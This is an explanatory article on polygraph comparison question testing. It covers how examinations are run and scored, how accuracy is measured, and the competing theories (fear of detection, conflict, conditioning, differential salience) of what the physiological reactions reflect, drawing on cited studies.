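# Polygraph comparison question testing and what arousal-based lie detection measures

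## How a comparison question polygraph test is run and scored

The comparison question test, called the control question test in older texts, is the most widely used polygraph procedure for judging whether a person is lying. An examiner attaches sensors to the person, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and compares the person's physical reactions to two kinds of question. Relevant questions are about the matter under investigation. Comparison questions are about other kinds of misconduct, where most people have something to hide. The examiner concludes that the person is lying about the matter if the relevant questions draw the stronger reactions, and telling the truth if the comparison questions do.

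Polygraph tests are used mainly in the United States, though Israel, Japan and Canada also use them widely. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of US scientists, most American police departments give polygraph tests to job applicants. Security agencies test both applicants and existing staff, and detectives test suspects in specific crimes. A 1988 federal law sharply limited employers' use of the polygraph, largely because of doubts about its validity. Courts differ on whether to admit the results as evidence.

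### What the instrument records

A polygraph records several bodily signals at once. Metal plates on two fingers pass a weak current through the skin to measure skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become more active. A cuff around the upper arm measures relative blood pressure, meaning changes in pressure rather than absolute values. Bands around the chest and abdomen track breathing. Some examiners add a light sensor on a fingertip, which detects the narrowing of small blood vessels. The tracings run side by side along a chart, formerly on a roll of paper and now usually on a screen.

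All these signals change with arousal, the bodily activation that accompanies fear, effort, attention and other states. Nobody has found a pattern unique to lying. Polygraph practitioners claim that the reactions are stronger when a person lies than at other times, not that the instrument measures deception directly.

People differ in their resting levels, in how strongly they react, and in which channel reacts most. A rise in skin conductance that is unusual for one person can be routine for another. The National Research Council explains that the absolute size of a reaction to a relevant question therefore cannot show whether the answer was true. Examiners instead compare each person's reactions to relevant questions with that person's reactions to other questions, and designing a polygraph test consists largely of choosing those other questions.

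### The relevant-irrelevant test and its replacement

The first widely used baseline questions carried no threat. Reid (1947), in *A Revised Questioning Technique in Lie-Detection Tests*, credited the relevant-irrelevant test, which uses such questions, to the examiner Leonarde Keeler. An examiner might ask a murder suspect "Do you live in Chicago?" and soon afterwards "Did you kill John Jones last Saturday night?" A guilty suspect should react more to the second question, and an innocent one should react about equally to both.

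The relevant-irrelevant test is flawed because anyone can tell which of those two questions matters, and an accusation of murder is alarming whether or not it is true. *A Critical Analysis of Matte's Analysis of the Directed Lie* (Honts and Gordon, 1998) reports results from a 1997 mock-crime experiment by Horowitz and colleagues. In that experiment, the test classified all 15 guilty participants as deceptive, but it also classified 11 of the 15 innocent participants as deceptive and cleared only three.

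John Reid, an examiner at the Chicago police crime laboratory, published the alternative in 1947. He added a question to the same list about a lesser offence that the suspect would probably lie about. In his example, the police suspect a burglar, John "Red" Brown, of murder. The examiner asks Brown about the murder and whether he has committed any burglaries since leaving prison. Reid reasoned that if Brown reacts more strongly to the burglary question than to the murder questions, he is very likely innocent of the murder.

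Reid also added a question about a fictitious killing, which he presented to the suspect as real. If the suspect reacted to it as strongly as to the actual crime, Reid concluded that he was afraid of being a suspect rather than guilty. Examiners later replaced the fictitious crime with a second question about a probable lie, according to *Question Formulation* (2009), an article in the trade journal *Polygraph*. The article also identifies a forerunner in Summers, a researcher who in 1939 was already pairing relevant questions with what he called "emotional standards", such as "Were you ever arrested?"

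Reid judged his charts as a whole, by eye. Cleve Backster, who ran a polygraph school in San Diego, introduced numerical scoring in the 1960s. From the 1970s, David Raskin and other psychologists at the University of Utah simplified the scoring and tested it in experiments. Their version is among the best documented, and *Utah Approach to Comparison Question Polygraph Testing* (Handler and Nelson, 2008) describes it step by step.

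### The questions

The relevant, probable-lie and neutral examples below come from Handler and Nelson's sample test about a bank robbery. The directed-lie example comes from a Utah script that Honts and Gordon reprint.

| Kind of question | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | "Did you rob that bank at [address] on [date]?" | "No", true or false |
| Probable-lie comparison | "Did you ever take anything that did not belong to you?" | "No", probably false |
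| Directed-lie comparison | "Before age 25, did you ever tell even one lie?" | "No", false on instruction |
| Neutral | "Are the lights turned on inside of this room right now?" | "Yes", true |

A relevant question should describe an act in plain words. Handler and Nelson advise against using legal jargon or mentioning motive or intent, because a liar can find an excuse in such wording and a truthful person may react to its vagueness.

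Probable-lie questions are deliberately vague. They cover the same general kind of behaviour as the offence (theft for a robbery, hurting people for an assault), but so broadly that hardly anyone could honestly answer "no". Examiners often restrict them to an earlier period of life so that they do not cover the offence itself. Three studies that Handler and Nelson cite found no clear and consistent advantage in this restriction.

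Directed-lie questions originated in US military intelligence, where examiners tested the same people repeatedly and probable-lie questions became less effective with repetition. The examiner tells the person to lie in response to these questions. In the Utah script, the person must think of a real occasion when they lied, without disclosing it, and keep it in mind while answering "no". The examiner says this will show whether the person still reacts normally when lying. The wording can be the same for everyone, and the examiner does not have to manoeuvre anyone into a denial.

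Directed lies also suit people who know how the test works. Honts first used them in his private practice in January 1984, when a suspect said he had been reading about polygraph tests and would not be able to answer "no" to the usual comparison questions. The man failed the test and later confessed.

With either kind of comparison question the prediction is the same, for reasons that are in dispute: liars will react more to the relevant questions and truthful people more to the comparison questions. (The concealed information test, a separate procedure, looks for a stronger reaction to a true detail of the crime, hidden among false ones, that only someone involved would recognise.)

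### One examination from start to finish

An examination starts with a pretest interview, which may take from 30 minutes to two hours or more. The examiner obtains consent, asks about the examinee's health and background, and explains the allegation. The examinee then gives their own account. In the Utah approach, the examiner does not interrupt, argue or accuse, although examiners in some other traditions behave more like interrogators. The examiner also uses the interview to gather material for the comparison questions.

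Next the examiner attaches the sensors and explains why the body reacts to lying. Handler and Nelson say openly that this is meant to leave the examinee believing that a lie will inevitably produce a physiological response. The examiner reinforces the belief with a demonstration. The examinee picks a number between 3 and 6, writes it down, and then denies having picked each number from 1 to 7 while the instrument records. The examiner can afterwards point to the reaction at the chosen number. Krapohl, Handler and Lynch (2022), in *Terminology Reference for the Science of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception*, also list technical uses for this "acquaintance test", namely adjusting the sensors, gauging how strongly the person reacts, and spotting attempts to beat the test. But persuasion is a large part of its purpose, and the National Research Council notes that the demonstrations sometimes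 involve deceiving the examinee. Some examiners have used secretly marked cards to make sure they name the right one.

The examiner then goes over every question aloud before the recorded test, so that none comes as a surprise. Probable-lie questions need particular care at this stage, because the test requires the examinee to answer "no" to them. The examiner presents these questions as a check on the person's character. If the examinee admits to some petty theft, the examiner shows a little dismay and either dismisses it as trivial or rewrites the question to begin "Other than what you told me about". The examiner also falsely implies that a lie on any question, including a comparison question, will mean failing the test. Under the scoring rules, a strong reaction to a comparison question counts in the examinee's favour.

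Once recording begins, the examiner asks the examinee to sit still and reads out the list of questions, pausing after each answer so that the tracings can settle. Handler and Nelson's robbery list has eleven questions. The first is whether the examinee understands that only reviewed questions will be asked, and the second is an unscored question that introduces the robbery. The other nine are three sets of a neutral, a comparison and a relevant question, in that order. One pass through the list makes one chart. The examiner runs at least three charts and changes the order of the questions each time, so that every relevant question has a chance to follow every comparison question.

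Between charts, the examiner asks whether any of the questions caused trouble. Handler and Nelson cite a 1999 review by Honts of 19 studies, covering 1,092 tests, which found that such discussion reduced the rate of missed liars by 54 percent. Some examiners think it is a mistake to review the comparison questions at this point, and a 2007 study found that doing so made no difference.

If the charts indicate deception, the examiner usually questions the examinee. According to the National Research Council, the examiner typically begins by telling examinees that they seem to be having a problem with a certain topic and asking why. Sometimes the examinee admits to something. If the answer instead reveals a misunderstanding, the examiner rewords the question and runs another chart.

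Admissions of this kind account for many failed polygraphs, so a person can fail without the physiological recording having decided the result. Between 1994 and 2001, about 27,000 examinations of FBI job applicants produced more than 5,800 verdicts of deception. The National Research Council reports that in almost 4,000 of those, the applicant had directly admitted something. Fewer than 1,800 verdicts rested clearly on the charts.

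### Scoring the charts

Most examiners today score charts numerically, and the standard method is a seven-position scale from −3 to +3. The scorer takes each channel separately and compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a nearby comparison question. A larger reaction to the relevant question gets a negative score, a larger reaction to the comparison question gets a positive one, and reactions of about the same size get zero.

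*The Utah Numerical Scoring System* (Bell, Raskin and colleagues, 1999) gives the rules for each channel. For skin conductance, a reaction twice as large as the other earns 1 point, three times as large earns 2, and four times as large earns 3, if the tracing is stable and the reaction is the largest on the chart. For blood pressure, a reaction one and a half times as large earns 1 point. For breathing, a reaction means suppression, which can be shallower or slower breathing, a brief stop, or a rise in the baseline of the tracing. The fingertip score depends on how much the pulse shrinks and for how long.

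The measurements in this example chart are invented. In the first pair of questions, the skin conductance tracing rises 5 millimetres after the comparison question and 16 after the relevant question. The reaction to the relevant question is larger by a ratio of 3.2 to 1, so the score is −2. The blood pressure tracing rises 4 millimetres and then 7, a ratio of 1.75 to 1, which gives −1. Breathing and finger pulse show no noticeable difference. In the second pair, the skin conductance reactions are nearly equal, but the blood pressure tracing rises 8 millimetres after the comparison question and 5 after the relevant one, which gives +1. In the third pair, the skin conductance tracing rises 5 millimetres and then 11, and breathing becomes shallow only after the relevant question.

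| Pair | Skin conductance | Blood pressure | Breathing | Finger pulse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Third | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Whole chart | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −4 |

Suppose the next two charts come to −3 and −1, for a grand total of −8. Under the Utah rule for a single-issue test, a total of −6 or lower means deceptive, +6 or higher means truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive, so this examinee is scored as deceptive. If the later charts had come to 0 and +2, the total would have been an inconclusive −2, and the examiner would have run two more charts and applied the same cutoffs to the total of all five. When a person might be truthful on some relevant questions and lying on others, the scorer totals each question separately and uses cutoffs of −3 and +3.

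Most scores in the invented chart are zero, as they are in real charts. Bell and colleagues tallied the scores from 50 laboratory examinations and found that more than 70 percent of the breathing and finger pulse scores were zero, compared with about half of the skin conductance and blood pressure scores. Most of the 2s and all of the 3s were for skin conductance, so it affects the verdict more than any other channel.

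Two trained people scoring the same charts by these rules usually reach nearly the same totals, with correlations above 0.9 in the Utah laboratory studies. This agreement doesn't show that their verdicts are right. The rules also differ between manuals. Jimmie Swinford described the US Defense Department's version in the same issue of *Polygraph* as Bell and colleagues. It gives a point when one skin conductance reaction is one and a half times as large as the other, while the Utah rules give zero for the same difference unless the larger reaction also lasts longer or has a more complex shape. Defense Department scorers, unlike Utah scorers, count faster or deeper breathing as a reaction. More recent systems are simpler. One scale allows only −1, 0 and +1, and Nelson (2011), in *Using the Empirical Scoring System*, recommends a method that inexperienced scorers can learn easily.

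### Specific incidents and screening

The bank robbery test is a specific-incident test, which asks about a known event, so the relevant questions can name the place and the day. A screening test has no known event to ask about, so its relevant questions have to be general. An agency that wants to find out whether an employee has ever spied, or whether an applicant has hidden a crime, might ask whether the person has ever given classified information to someone without authorisation. The US Department of Energy has screened staff with the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, which uses directed-lie comparison questions.

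General questions make it harder to say what a correct result would be. An employee asked about classified information may remember carrying a badly wrapped report down a corridor and react, while another who did the same thing thinks nothing of it. The National Research Council learned that 85 of the first 2,000 people tested in the Department of Energy's programme had shown significant reactions and were cleared after admitting minor infractions. Those results are false alarms if the test is meant to catch spies, but successes if it is meant to catch any infraction. In the latter case, the test presumably missed many other people, since almost everyone with a security clearance has reportedly broken some minor rule. Bell and colleagues state that the research behind the Utah scoring system covers specific-incident tests and has not validated the system for screening employees.

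### Measuring how well a test sorts liars from truth tellers

Two rates describe how a test performs at a given cutoff. Sensitivity is the share of liars whom the examiner judges deceptive. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people whom the examiner judges deceptive. Suppose that five liars and five truthful people take a test and receive these totals:

- Liars: −11, −8, −6, −1, +4
- Truthful people: −7, −2, +5, +7, +10

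If a total of −6 or lower counts as deceptive, the examiner catches three of the five liars (60 percent sensitivity) and wrongly accuses one of the five truthful people (a 20 percent false positive rate). If every total below zero counts as deceptive, sensitivity rises to 80 percent and the false positive rate to 40 percent. Moving the cutoff does not make the test any better or worse, and the National Research Council stresses that where to set the cutoff is a policy choice about which mistakes matter more.

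Tests can be compared using the accuracy index, which does not depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth teller. Statisticians also call it AUROC, and the National Research Council writes it as A. The ten people above form 25 pairs of one liar and one truthful person. The liar has the lower total in 20 of those pairs, so A is 20/25, or 0.8. A is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

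According to the National Research Council, on a typical curve with an index of 0.8, an examiner who wants to be equally accurate with liars and truthful people will classify 72.5 percent of each group correctly. An examiner who wants to catch 88 percent of liars will also accuse half of the truthful people.

Polygraph studies more often report the percentage of correct decisions, which depends heavily on how they count inconclusive results. In the 1997 experiment by Horowitz and colleagues, 15 guilty participants took a probable-lie test. Eight failed, three passed and four had inconclusive results. The table in Bell and colleagues lists the test as 53 percent correct with the inconclusive results included and 73 percent correct without them.

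## The view that the test reveals fear of being caught in a lie

Examiners have traditionally explained the comparison question test by saying that liars fear exposure on the relevant questions, while truthful people worry more about the comparison questions. The idea is older than the test. Marston, an early researcher, found in 1917 that people's blood pressure rose when they lied, and he described the underlying state as fear. Researchers outside the profession still describe the test similarly. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, a paper from February 2026, refers to questioning that would induce fear or stress.

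### Psychological set

Practitioners call their theory psychological set. Its central assumption is that an examinee's concern will focus on "the questions that pose the greatest risk" of a bad result (Honts and Reavy, *Effects of Comparison Question Type and Between Test Stimulation*, 2009). Charles Honts, a psychologist at Boise State University and an examiner for more than 30 years, is one of the test's leading defenders.

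In the bank robbery test, the robber answers "no" to both "Did you rob that bank?" and "Did you ever take anything that did not belong to you?" Both answers are lies, but the robber may go to prison if the examiner catches the first, while the second may concern only a petty theft years ago. The robber therefore dreads the robbery question and reacts to it more strongly than to the other question.

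An innocent suspect also knows that the robbery question matters, and may well react to it, but can answer it truthfully without hesitation. The comparison question about taking things is harder to answer because, after the pretest interview, an admission looks bad, a denial is probably a lie, and any lie seems to mean failing the test. The innocent suspect therefore reacts more strongly to the comparison question, which seems the most likely to make them fail.

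The Utah psychologist David Raskin gave a fuller version in 1979. He argued that a question's effect depends partly on its "signal value" and partly on how much thought it demands. Signal value comes from the examinee's wish to pass and the way the examiner has prepared the test. A vague question about years of past behaviour makes a person search their memory, while a question about one robbery does not. *Psychophysiological Mechanisms in Deception Detection* (Handler and Honts, 2007), an overview in the American Polygraph Association's journal, explains that for innocent people both factors give the comparison questions the stronger effect. For guilty people, the signal value of the relevant questions outweighs the rest.

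The theory does not require a bodily reaction unique to lying, nor does it require innocent people to be calm. An innocent suspect can be frightened throughout the test and still pass, as long as the comparison questions are more worrying than the relevant ones. The theory also gives a reason for the demonstration with the numbers, since a liar who doubts that the instrument works is less afraid of being caught.

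Raskin also found some physiological evidence of threat. Psychologists distinguish the orienting response, an automatic reaction to something new or personally significant, from the defensive response, a protective reaction to something painful or threatening. Heart rate tends to fall in an orienting response and rise in a defensive one. Raskin tracked examinees' heart rate, blood pressure and blood vessels second by second after relevant questions. Heart rate rose and then fell, while the blood vessels narrowed, which suggested a defensive response. He could not find the same pattern in concealed information tests. This difference fits the idea that the comparison question test is threatening in a way that recognition alone is not. However, Handler and Honts call the boundary between the two responses "fuzzy at best".

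Other evidence is less favourable. If examinees fix their attention on the most threatening questions, their reactions to the other questions should fade as the test goes on. *Effect of Habituation to Least Threatening Zone Questions* reports signs of this from one examiner's 39 years of practice. Reactions to the most threatening questions held steady or grew from chart to chart, and the examiner suspected that people were getting used to the less threatening ones. But Handler and Honts report that, in the data behind a computer scoring system, the gap between reactions to the two kinds of question was about the same on the third chart as on the first, for both liars and truth tellers.

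Handler and Honts also cite a 2007 experiment by Offe and Offe, who asked participants how stressful they had found the questions. Guilty and innocent participants reported similar stress over the comparison questions and differed only over the relevant ones. Psychological set implies that the comparison questions should have troubled the innocent participants more than the guilty ones.

### Punishment, conflict and conditioning

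In 1961 R. C. Davis set out three explanations of why liars react, and defenders of the test still draw on them. One of them, the threat-of-punishment theory, is the closest to psychological set. According to this theory, liars react because so much depends on whether the lie succeeds. It may well fail, but it is their only chance of escaping punishment.

If the test reveals fear of being caught in a lie, reactions should be stronger when the stakes are higher, and the test should work better in criminal investigations than in laboratories. Some evidence supports this. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, combined 138 datasets and found that the test performed better when examinees were more motivated. Handler and Honts cite a 2004 comparison by Pollina and colleagues that found weaker cardiovascular reactions in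 mock crimes than in real cases.

The test also works when people have almost nothing to fear, which counts against this view. Krapohl and Dutton (2020), in *A Proposed Framework for Polygraph Test Questions*, cite laboratory studies that reported high accuracy although the participants had little reason to fear detection. Higher stakes may strengthen the reactions, but a threat of punishment is not needed to produce them.

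Conflict theory attributes the reaction to two incompatible impulses. A lifetime of answering straightforwardly inclines a person to tell the truth, while the circumstances push them to deny it. Davis proposed that the two impulses together produce a larger reaction than either would alone. Guilty people should feel the most conflict over the relevant questions, because those give them the strongest motive to lie.

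If the reaction comes from a conflict over what to say, as conflict theory holds, it should depend on having to answer. But the National Research Council notes that in several experiments from the 1960s, people reacted even when they gave no spoken answer. A defender could reply that a silent person still feels drawn to both answers, but then the theory no longer ties the reaction to the act of lying. Handler and Honts describe the results of experiments on conflict theory as mixed.

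The third explanation is conditioning, in which a neutral event comes to trigger a reaction because of what has accompanied it in the past. In one version, people learn while growing up to associate lying with unpleasant emotion, and a question that calls for a lie brings back that emotion. In another, the crime is so intense that a single experience is enough to condition the reaction. A question about a killing reminds the killer of it and triggers a weaker form of the original reaction, while an innocent person has no such memory.

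There is good evidence that such bodily reactions can be learned. But the second version of the theory predicts a reaction to the memory of the crime, whether or not the person is lying, and a truthful victim or witness may have an equally strong memory. Krapohl and Dutton describe two reanalyses of a 1977 study of real cases, in which almost all the truthful people wrongly judged deceptive were victims. This finding is compatible with conditioning, but it means a conditioned reaction is not a reliable sign of a lie.

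The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that nobody had investigated any of these theories in detail in polygraph testing.

### A mock theft with 250 participants

Honts and Reavy designed their experiment mainly to compare probable-lie with directed-lie questions, but it also tests whether guilt reverses the pattern of reactions. They recruited 250 people through Craigslist and randomly assigned them to be guilty or innocent. Guilty participants went to a university building, took an envelope from an office door, and hid the $20 bill they found inside. Innocent participants delivered an envelope to the same door. Everyone then took a polygraph test about the theft and could earn a $20 bonus for passing.

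Half of each group had probable-lie questions and half had directed-lie questions. The examiners discussed the questions between charts with about half of the participants. Three of the four examiners were newly trained, and none of the four knew who was guilty. A computer program scored the charts, and Honts and Reavy applied cutoffs of +6 and −6, as in the Utah rule.

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
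| Mean score, probable-lie questions | −25.7 | +15.2 |
| Mean score, directed-lie questions | −21.3 | +16.6 |
| Judged deceptive | 110 of 125 (88%) | 39 of 125 (31%) |
| Judged truthful | 14 (11%) | 84 (67%) |
| Inconclusive | 1 (1%) | 2 (2%) |

On average, the scores reversed as psychological set predicts. Whether a participant was guilty accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in the scores, and the type of comparison question accounted for less than 1 percent. *The comparison question polygraph test* (2015), the journal version of the study, adds that guilt accounted for 29 percent of the variation when an experienced examiner scored the charts without knowing who was guilty.

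Many participants did not show the reversal. Scores varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 26 points, and almost a third of the innocent participants scored as deceptive. This share is about three times the average error rate for innocent people in the earlier laboratory studies that Honts and Reavy list.

Discussing the questions between charts helped the innocent participants. The program classified 23 percent of them as deceptive with discussion and 40 percent without. This fits psychological set, since one purpose of the discussion is to keep the comparison questions on the examinee's mind. Among guilty participants, the program classified 13 percent as truthful with discussion and 9 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract of the 2009 report says that discussion helped catch more liars, but these figures do not support that.

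Because Honts and Reavy assigned guilt at random, the difference in scores must come from something about being guilty. But unlike the innocent participants, the guilty ones had taken the money, remembered taking it, had the bill on them, and were lying about it. They may also have been afraid of exposure, but the experiment did not measure fear, and they stood to lose only a $20 bonus. The same reversal could appear if people react to whatever is most significant to them.

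### Pupil size in 24 men

*Effectiveness of pupil diameter in a probable-lie comparison question test for deception* (Webb, Honts and colleagues, 2009) looked for the reversal in a different bodily signal, the widening of the pupils, which happens with mental effort and sometimes with emotion. Half of the 24 men in the experiment stole $20 from a secretary's purse, and every man was offered $50 for passing the test. During the test, a small camera in a pair of goggles recorded each man's right pupil.

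The innocent men's pupils widened more after the comparison questions than after the relevant ones, as the theory predicts. The guilty men's pupils showed no reliable difference. Pupil size still separated the two groups about as well as skin conductance did, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.59, but mainly because of the innocent men's reactions.

Webb and colleagues suggest that pupil size in this test reflects mental effort more than fear. An innocent man lies only on the comparison questions, so those take more effort, while a guilty man lies on both kinds and makes a similar effort on each. They suggest that the traditional polygraph channels can still respond more strongly to the relevant questions when a man is guilty, because those questions stir more emotion in him. Webb and colleagues call these ideas speculative, and their data cannot separate effort from emotion.

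Question length is another complication. The comparison questions averaged 16 words and the relevant questions seven, and the pupils were widest at about the time the examiner finished speaking. The difference in length may have exaggerated the innocent men's reactions to the comparison questions and hidden a stronger reaction to the relevant questions among the guilty, but it cannot alone explain why the two groups differed, because both heard the same questions. Twelve men in each group could also have been too few to reveal a modest difference. In an earlier mock-crime experiment by Bradley and Janisse (1981), pupil size did not distinguish guilty from innocent people during a comparison question test.

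### Why defenders favour directed lies

Honts and Reavy found that the two kinds of comparison question performed equally well in their experiment, so they recommend directed lies on practical grounds. Directed lies have standard wording and demand less of the examiner. With probable lies, the examiner has to judge which past misdeeds will worry a particular person enough, and Honts and Reavy say that many examiners lack the psychological training for this. Some examinees find probable-lie questions offensive or refuse to answer them. Lawyers and jurors may also mistake a strong reaction to one of these questions for a sign of guilt.

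Directed-lie questions spread partly because examinees complained. Krapohl and Dutton, who were present at the time, recall that US government screening programmes adopted them in the early 1990s after many employees objected to intrusive probable-lie questions. Some had lost their security clearances because of what they admitted in their answers. Examiners therefore began telling people not to reveal the misdeed they had in mind, a rule that Krapohl and Dutton say was "based on politics rather than science".

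There is also some evidence that directed lies protect innocent people. Honts and Raskin reported in 1988 on 25 criminal suspects whose guilt or innocence they had confirmed. Each test included one directed-lie question alongside the probable-lie questions, and each researcher scored the other's charts with and without it. Including the directed lie raised the innocent suspects' average score from +4.7 to +9.0. Without it, two of the ten innocent suspects who received a definite verdict failed, but none failed when it was included. The guilty suspects' average moved from −13.8 to −11.5, and one guilty suspect's result changed from inconclusive to truthful. The sample is too small to establish that directed lies are more accurate.

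Critics within the profession have objected that a directed lie is easy to see through and so invites attempts to beat the test. Honts and Reavy asked participants afterwards whether they had tried to beat it. Among the guilty, 71 percent of those given directed-lie questions said they had, compared with 84 percent of those given probable-lie questions. The attempts had no measurable effect on the scores, but these participants were improvising, so the result does not show what trained examinees could do.

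### What a directed lie does to the fear theory

A person telling a directed lie has almost no reason to fear being caught, because the examiner asked for the lie, knows the answer is false, and will not punish it. If people react to lies because they fear detection, an innocent person should react very little to a directed lie and fail the test by reacting more to the relevant questions. But the innocent participants in Honts and Reavy's experiment scored as well with directed lies as with probable lies. Krapohl and Dutton conclude that fear of detection cannot explain the reactions to directed lies.

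Defenders answer that innocent people worry instead about showing that they react normally when they lie, so they concentrate on the directed lies. The examiner has told them that the test will be inconclusive unless those lies produce a proper reaction. Honts and Gordon describe how early users of the method reinforced this warning with the number demonstration, going ahead with the examination only if the instrument had detected the lie about the number.

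This answer includes the idea from psychological set that people attend to the questions that seem to decide the result, but not the idea that both groups fear being caught. The guilty person hopes that a lie will go unnoticed, while the innocent person hopes that a lie will be detected. If both states of mind produce strong reactions, a strong reaction alone does not show that someone fears being caught.

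The content of the directed lie matters too. In the 1997 experiment by Horowitz and colleagues, some participants told directed lies about their own past and others told them in answer to trivial neutral questions. With personal lies, the test correctly classified 11 of 15 guilty participants and 13 of 15 innocent ones. With trivial lies, it correctly classified 8 guilty participants and 10 innocent ones. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that the question works better when it touches on a personal memory, and that saying something false on instruction is not enough. Krapohl and Dutton add that a directed lie gives the examinee an extra task, remembering to answer that question differently from the others.

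Some of the test's defenders no longer rely on fear alone. Handler and Honts think fear is likely to be present when examiners test real suspects, but they do not think it is the only cause of the reactions. They list guilt, excitement, the complexity of a question "or even delight" among the other possible causes, and suggest that the causes may differ completely from one person to another.

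## The view that the test responds to significant questions, whether or not the answer is a lie

In 2010 several polygraph researchers proposed that their profession replace the term "psychological set" with "differential salience." Salience is how much a question stands out to the examinee. On this view, examinees react more strongly to the questions that matter more to them, whether for emotional, cognitive or learned reasons. The idea had already been circulating for some years, and the glossary by Krapohl and colleagues now calls salience the most parsimonious explanation of how people react in the comparison question test.

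This view makes the same predictions about liars and truthful people, but doesn't require either group to be afraid. Nelson (2015), in *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*, argues that the older theory cannot explain directed lies or why the test works on psychopaths, who are slow to learn fear. He adds that the theory would require the sensors to distinguish between emotions, which they cannot do.

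### The orienting response

The salience view draws on research into the orienting response, which Ivan Pavlov noticed in his experiments on dogs. When something unexpected happened, a dog would turn to investigate and fail to respond to the signal it had learned. Familiar things can also trigger the response if they matter to the person. The National Research Council gives the example of a guest at a noisy party who seems not to notice the other conversations until someone in one of them mentions the guest's name.

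In the 1960s the psychologist E. N. Sokolov proposed that the brain builds a model of its surroundings and compares each new stimulus with it. As Handler and Honts (2007) explain, a stimulus can trigger an orienting response either because it does not fit the model or because it matches something remembered as important. A stimulus that recurs without consequences gradually loses its effect, a process called habituation. Significant stimuli produce larger reactions that fade more slowly.

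On this view, the robbery question in a polygraph test matches the robber's memory of the robbery. An innocent suspect has no such memory, but may well remember the petty theft that the comparison question brings to mind. Handler and Honts point out that people also react to the number they picked in a number test, although that number arguably carries little emotion.

The bodily signs of an orienting response include a rise in skin conductance, narrower blood vessels in the limbs and a brief suppression of breathing, all of which polygraph examiners score. Nelson reports that polygraph research links deception to a slowing heart rate, which fits orienting better than fight or flight. This evidence is not conclusive, because Raskin attributed the fall in heart rate he saw after relevant questions to a reflex that counteracts rising blood pressure.

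### Dichotomization theory

In 1977 the psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar combined orienting and habituation in what he called dichotomization theory. According to this theory, people sort stimuli into two categories, relevant and neutral, and get used to each category separately. The reaction to a stimulus shrinks with the number of earlier stimuli from the same category, regardless of how many came from the other.

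Suppose someone picks one of five cards, and an examiner asks about all five in repeated rounds. After two rounds, the person has heard about the chosen card twice and about the other cards eight times in total. If those four cards all count as "not mine", the reaction to them has had eight chances to fade, compared with two for the reaction to the chosen card.

This arithmetic does less to explain the comparison question test, where relevant and comparison questions can be equally common. The Utah robbery list, for instance, has three of each. Steller, a German researcher, argued in 1987 that the theory still applies, because guilty and innocent people sort the questions differently. Handler and Honts raise the difficulty that examinees react to both kinds of question, whereas a strict division into two categories might suggest that they would react to one and ignore the other. The theory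 also implies that liars get used to the relevant questions more slowly than truthful people do, but the scoring data that Handler and Honts reviewed showed no such difference. Krapohl and colleagues note that the polygraph field has not generally accepted the theory.

### Telling the truth about the chosen card

If the test responds to significant questions, such a question should be able to produce a large reaction even when the answer is true. Kugelmass, Lieblich and Bergman (1967), in *The Role of "Lying" in Psychophysiological Detection*, tested this by having each participant choose a card and then answer questions about a series of cards while the researchers recorded the skin's electrical response. In the standard procedure, participants denied having taken any of the cards. In the other, they answered "yes" to every question, so their answer about the chosen card was true.

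For a participant who has chosen card 15, the answers work out like this:

| Card in the question | Answering "no" every time | Answering "yes" every time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | True | False |
| 15 (chosen) | False | True |
| 17 | True | False |

If people reacted to their own lies, the chosen card should have drawn the weakest reaction when they said "yes" to every card, because it was the only one they told the truth about. But it drew the larger reaction under both procedures. Kugelmass and colleagues identified the chosen card more often than chance with both, at rates that did not differ significantly.

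An ordinary polygraph test cannot separate the effect of hearing a question from the effect of answering it falsely, because the answer follows the question almost at once. According to the National Research Council, the reaction comes from the deceptive answer in the theories behind the comparison question test, but from the question itself in orienting theory, so the person might not need to answer at all. Making people wait before they answer is another way to separate the two effects. Krapohl and colleagues cite a 1980 paper by Dawson on this method, which showed that reactions were tied more closely to the question than to the false answer.

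In *Implications of laboratory research for the detection of deception*, Orne (1972) stresses that the people in the card experiment who said "yes" to everything were still trying to hide which card was theirs. He concludes that the reaction comes from a motivated intention to deceive, not from the act of lying. In an earlier experiment, he and Gustafson had asked people to deny every card, and identified the chosen card hardly more often than chance. They did far better with a second group, who had first heard a recording claiming that only intelligent and mature people could fool the lie detector. Both groups told the same lie, but the second had more reason to care about it. This result fits Orne's explanation and the salience view equally well.

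Lying may still make people easier to detect. MacLaren and Bradley (1998), in *Conditioning of Expectations in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, list several studies of the concealed information test in which people were easier to detect when they falsely said "no" than when they stayed silent, repeated the item or answered truthfully. But in all of those studies, the researchers also did better than chance at detecting people who knew the critical details and did not lie about them.

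In their own experiment, MacLaren and Bradley tested whether people need to recognise an item to react to it. They had 135 students read about a fictional murder and then listen to six lists of possible details, answering "no" to each item. In the first five lists, the correct detail was always item B for some students and always item E for others, so these students learned where to expect it. For the remaining students, the position varied. In the sixth list, item B was the colour red.

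In two of the nine groups, item B broke the pattern. One group expected an irrelevant colour and heard the correct one, while the other expected the correct colour and heard an irrelevant one. Across both groups, students' skin responses to "red" averaged 0.58 standard deviations above their own mean for the whole test, compared with 0.20 below it in the other seven groups. So some students reacted strongly while truthfully denying a colour that had nothing to do with the crime they had read about. Among students who expected the correct colour at B and heard it, only a third showed the telltale reaction. Those groups had just 15 students each, and this was not a comparison question test, but the experiment shows that surprise can produce the reaction in someone who is telling the truth, and that a lie can go undetected without surprise.

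### From "deception indicated" to "significant response"

The US government built this reasoning into the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, its screening test with directed-lie questions. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's *A Comparison of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates* (1995), which sets out the theory behind the test, argues that polygraph tests "detect neither deception nor guilt". In its account, a more significant question attracts more attention, which produces more arousal, so an examiner can infer a question's significance from the arousal.

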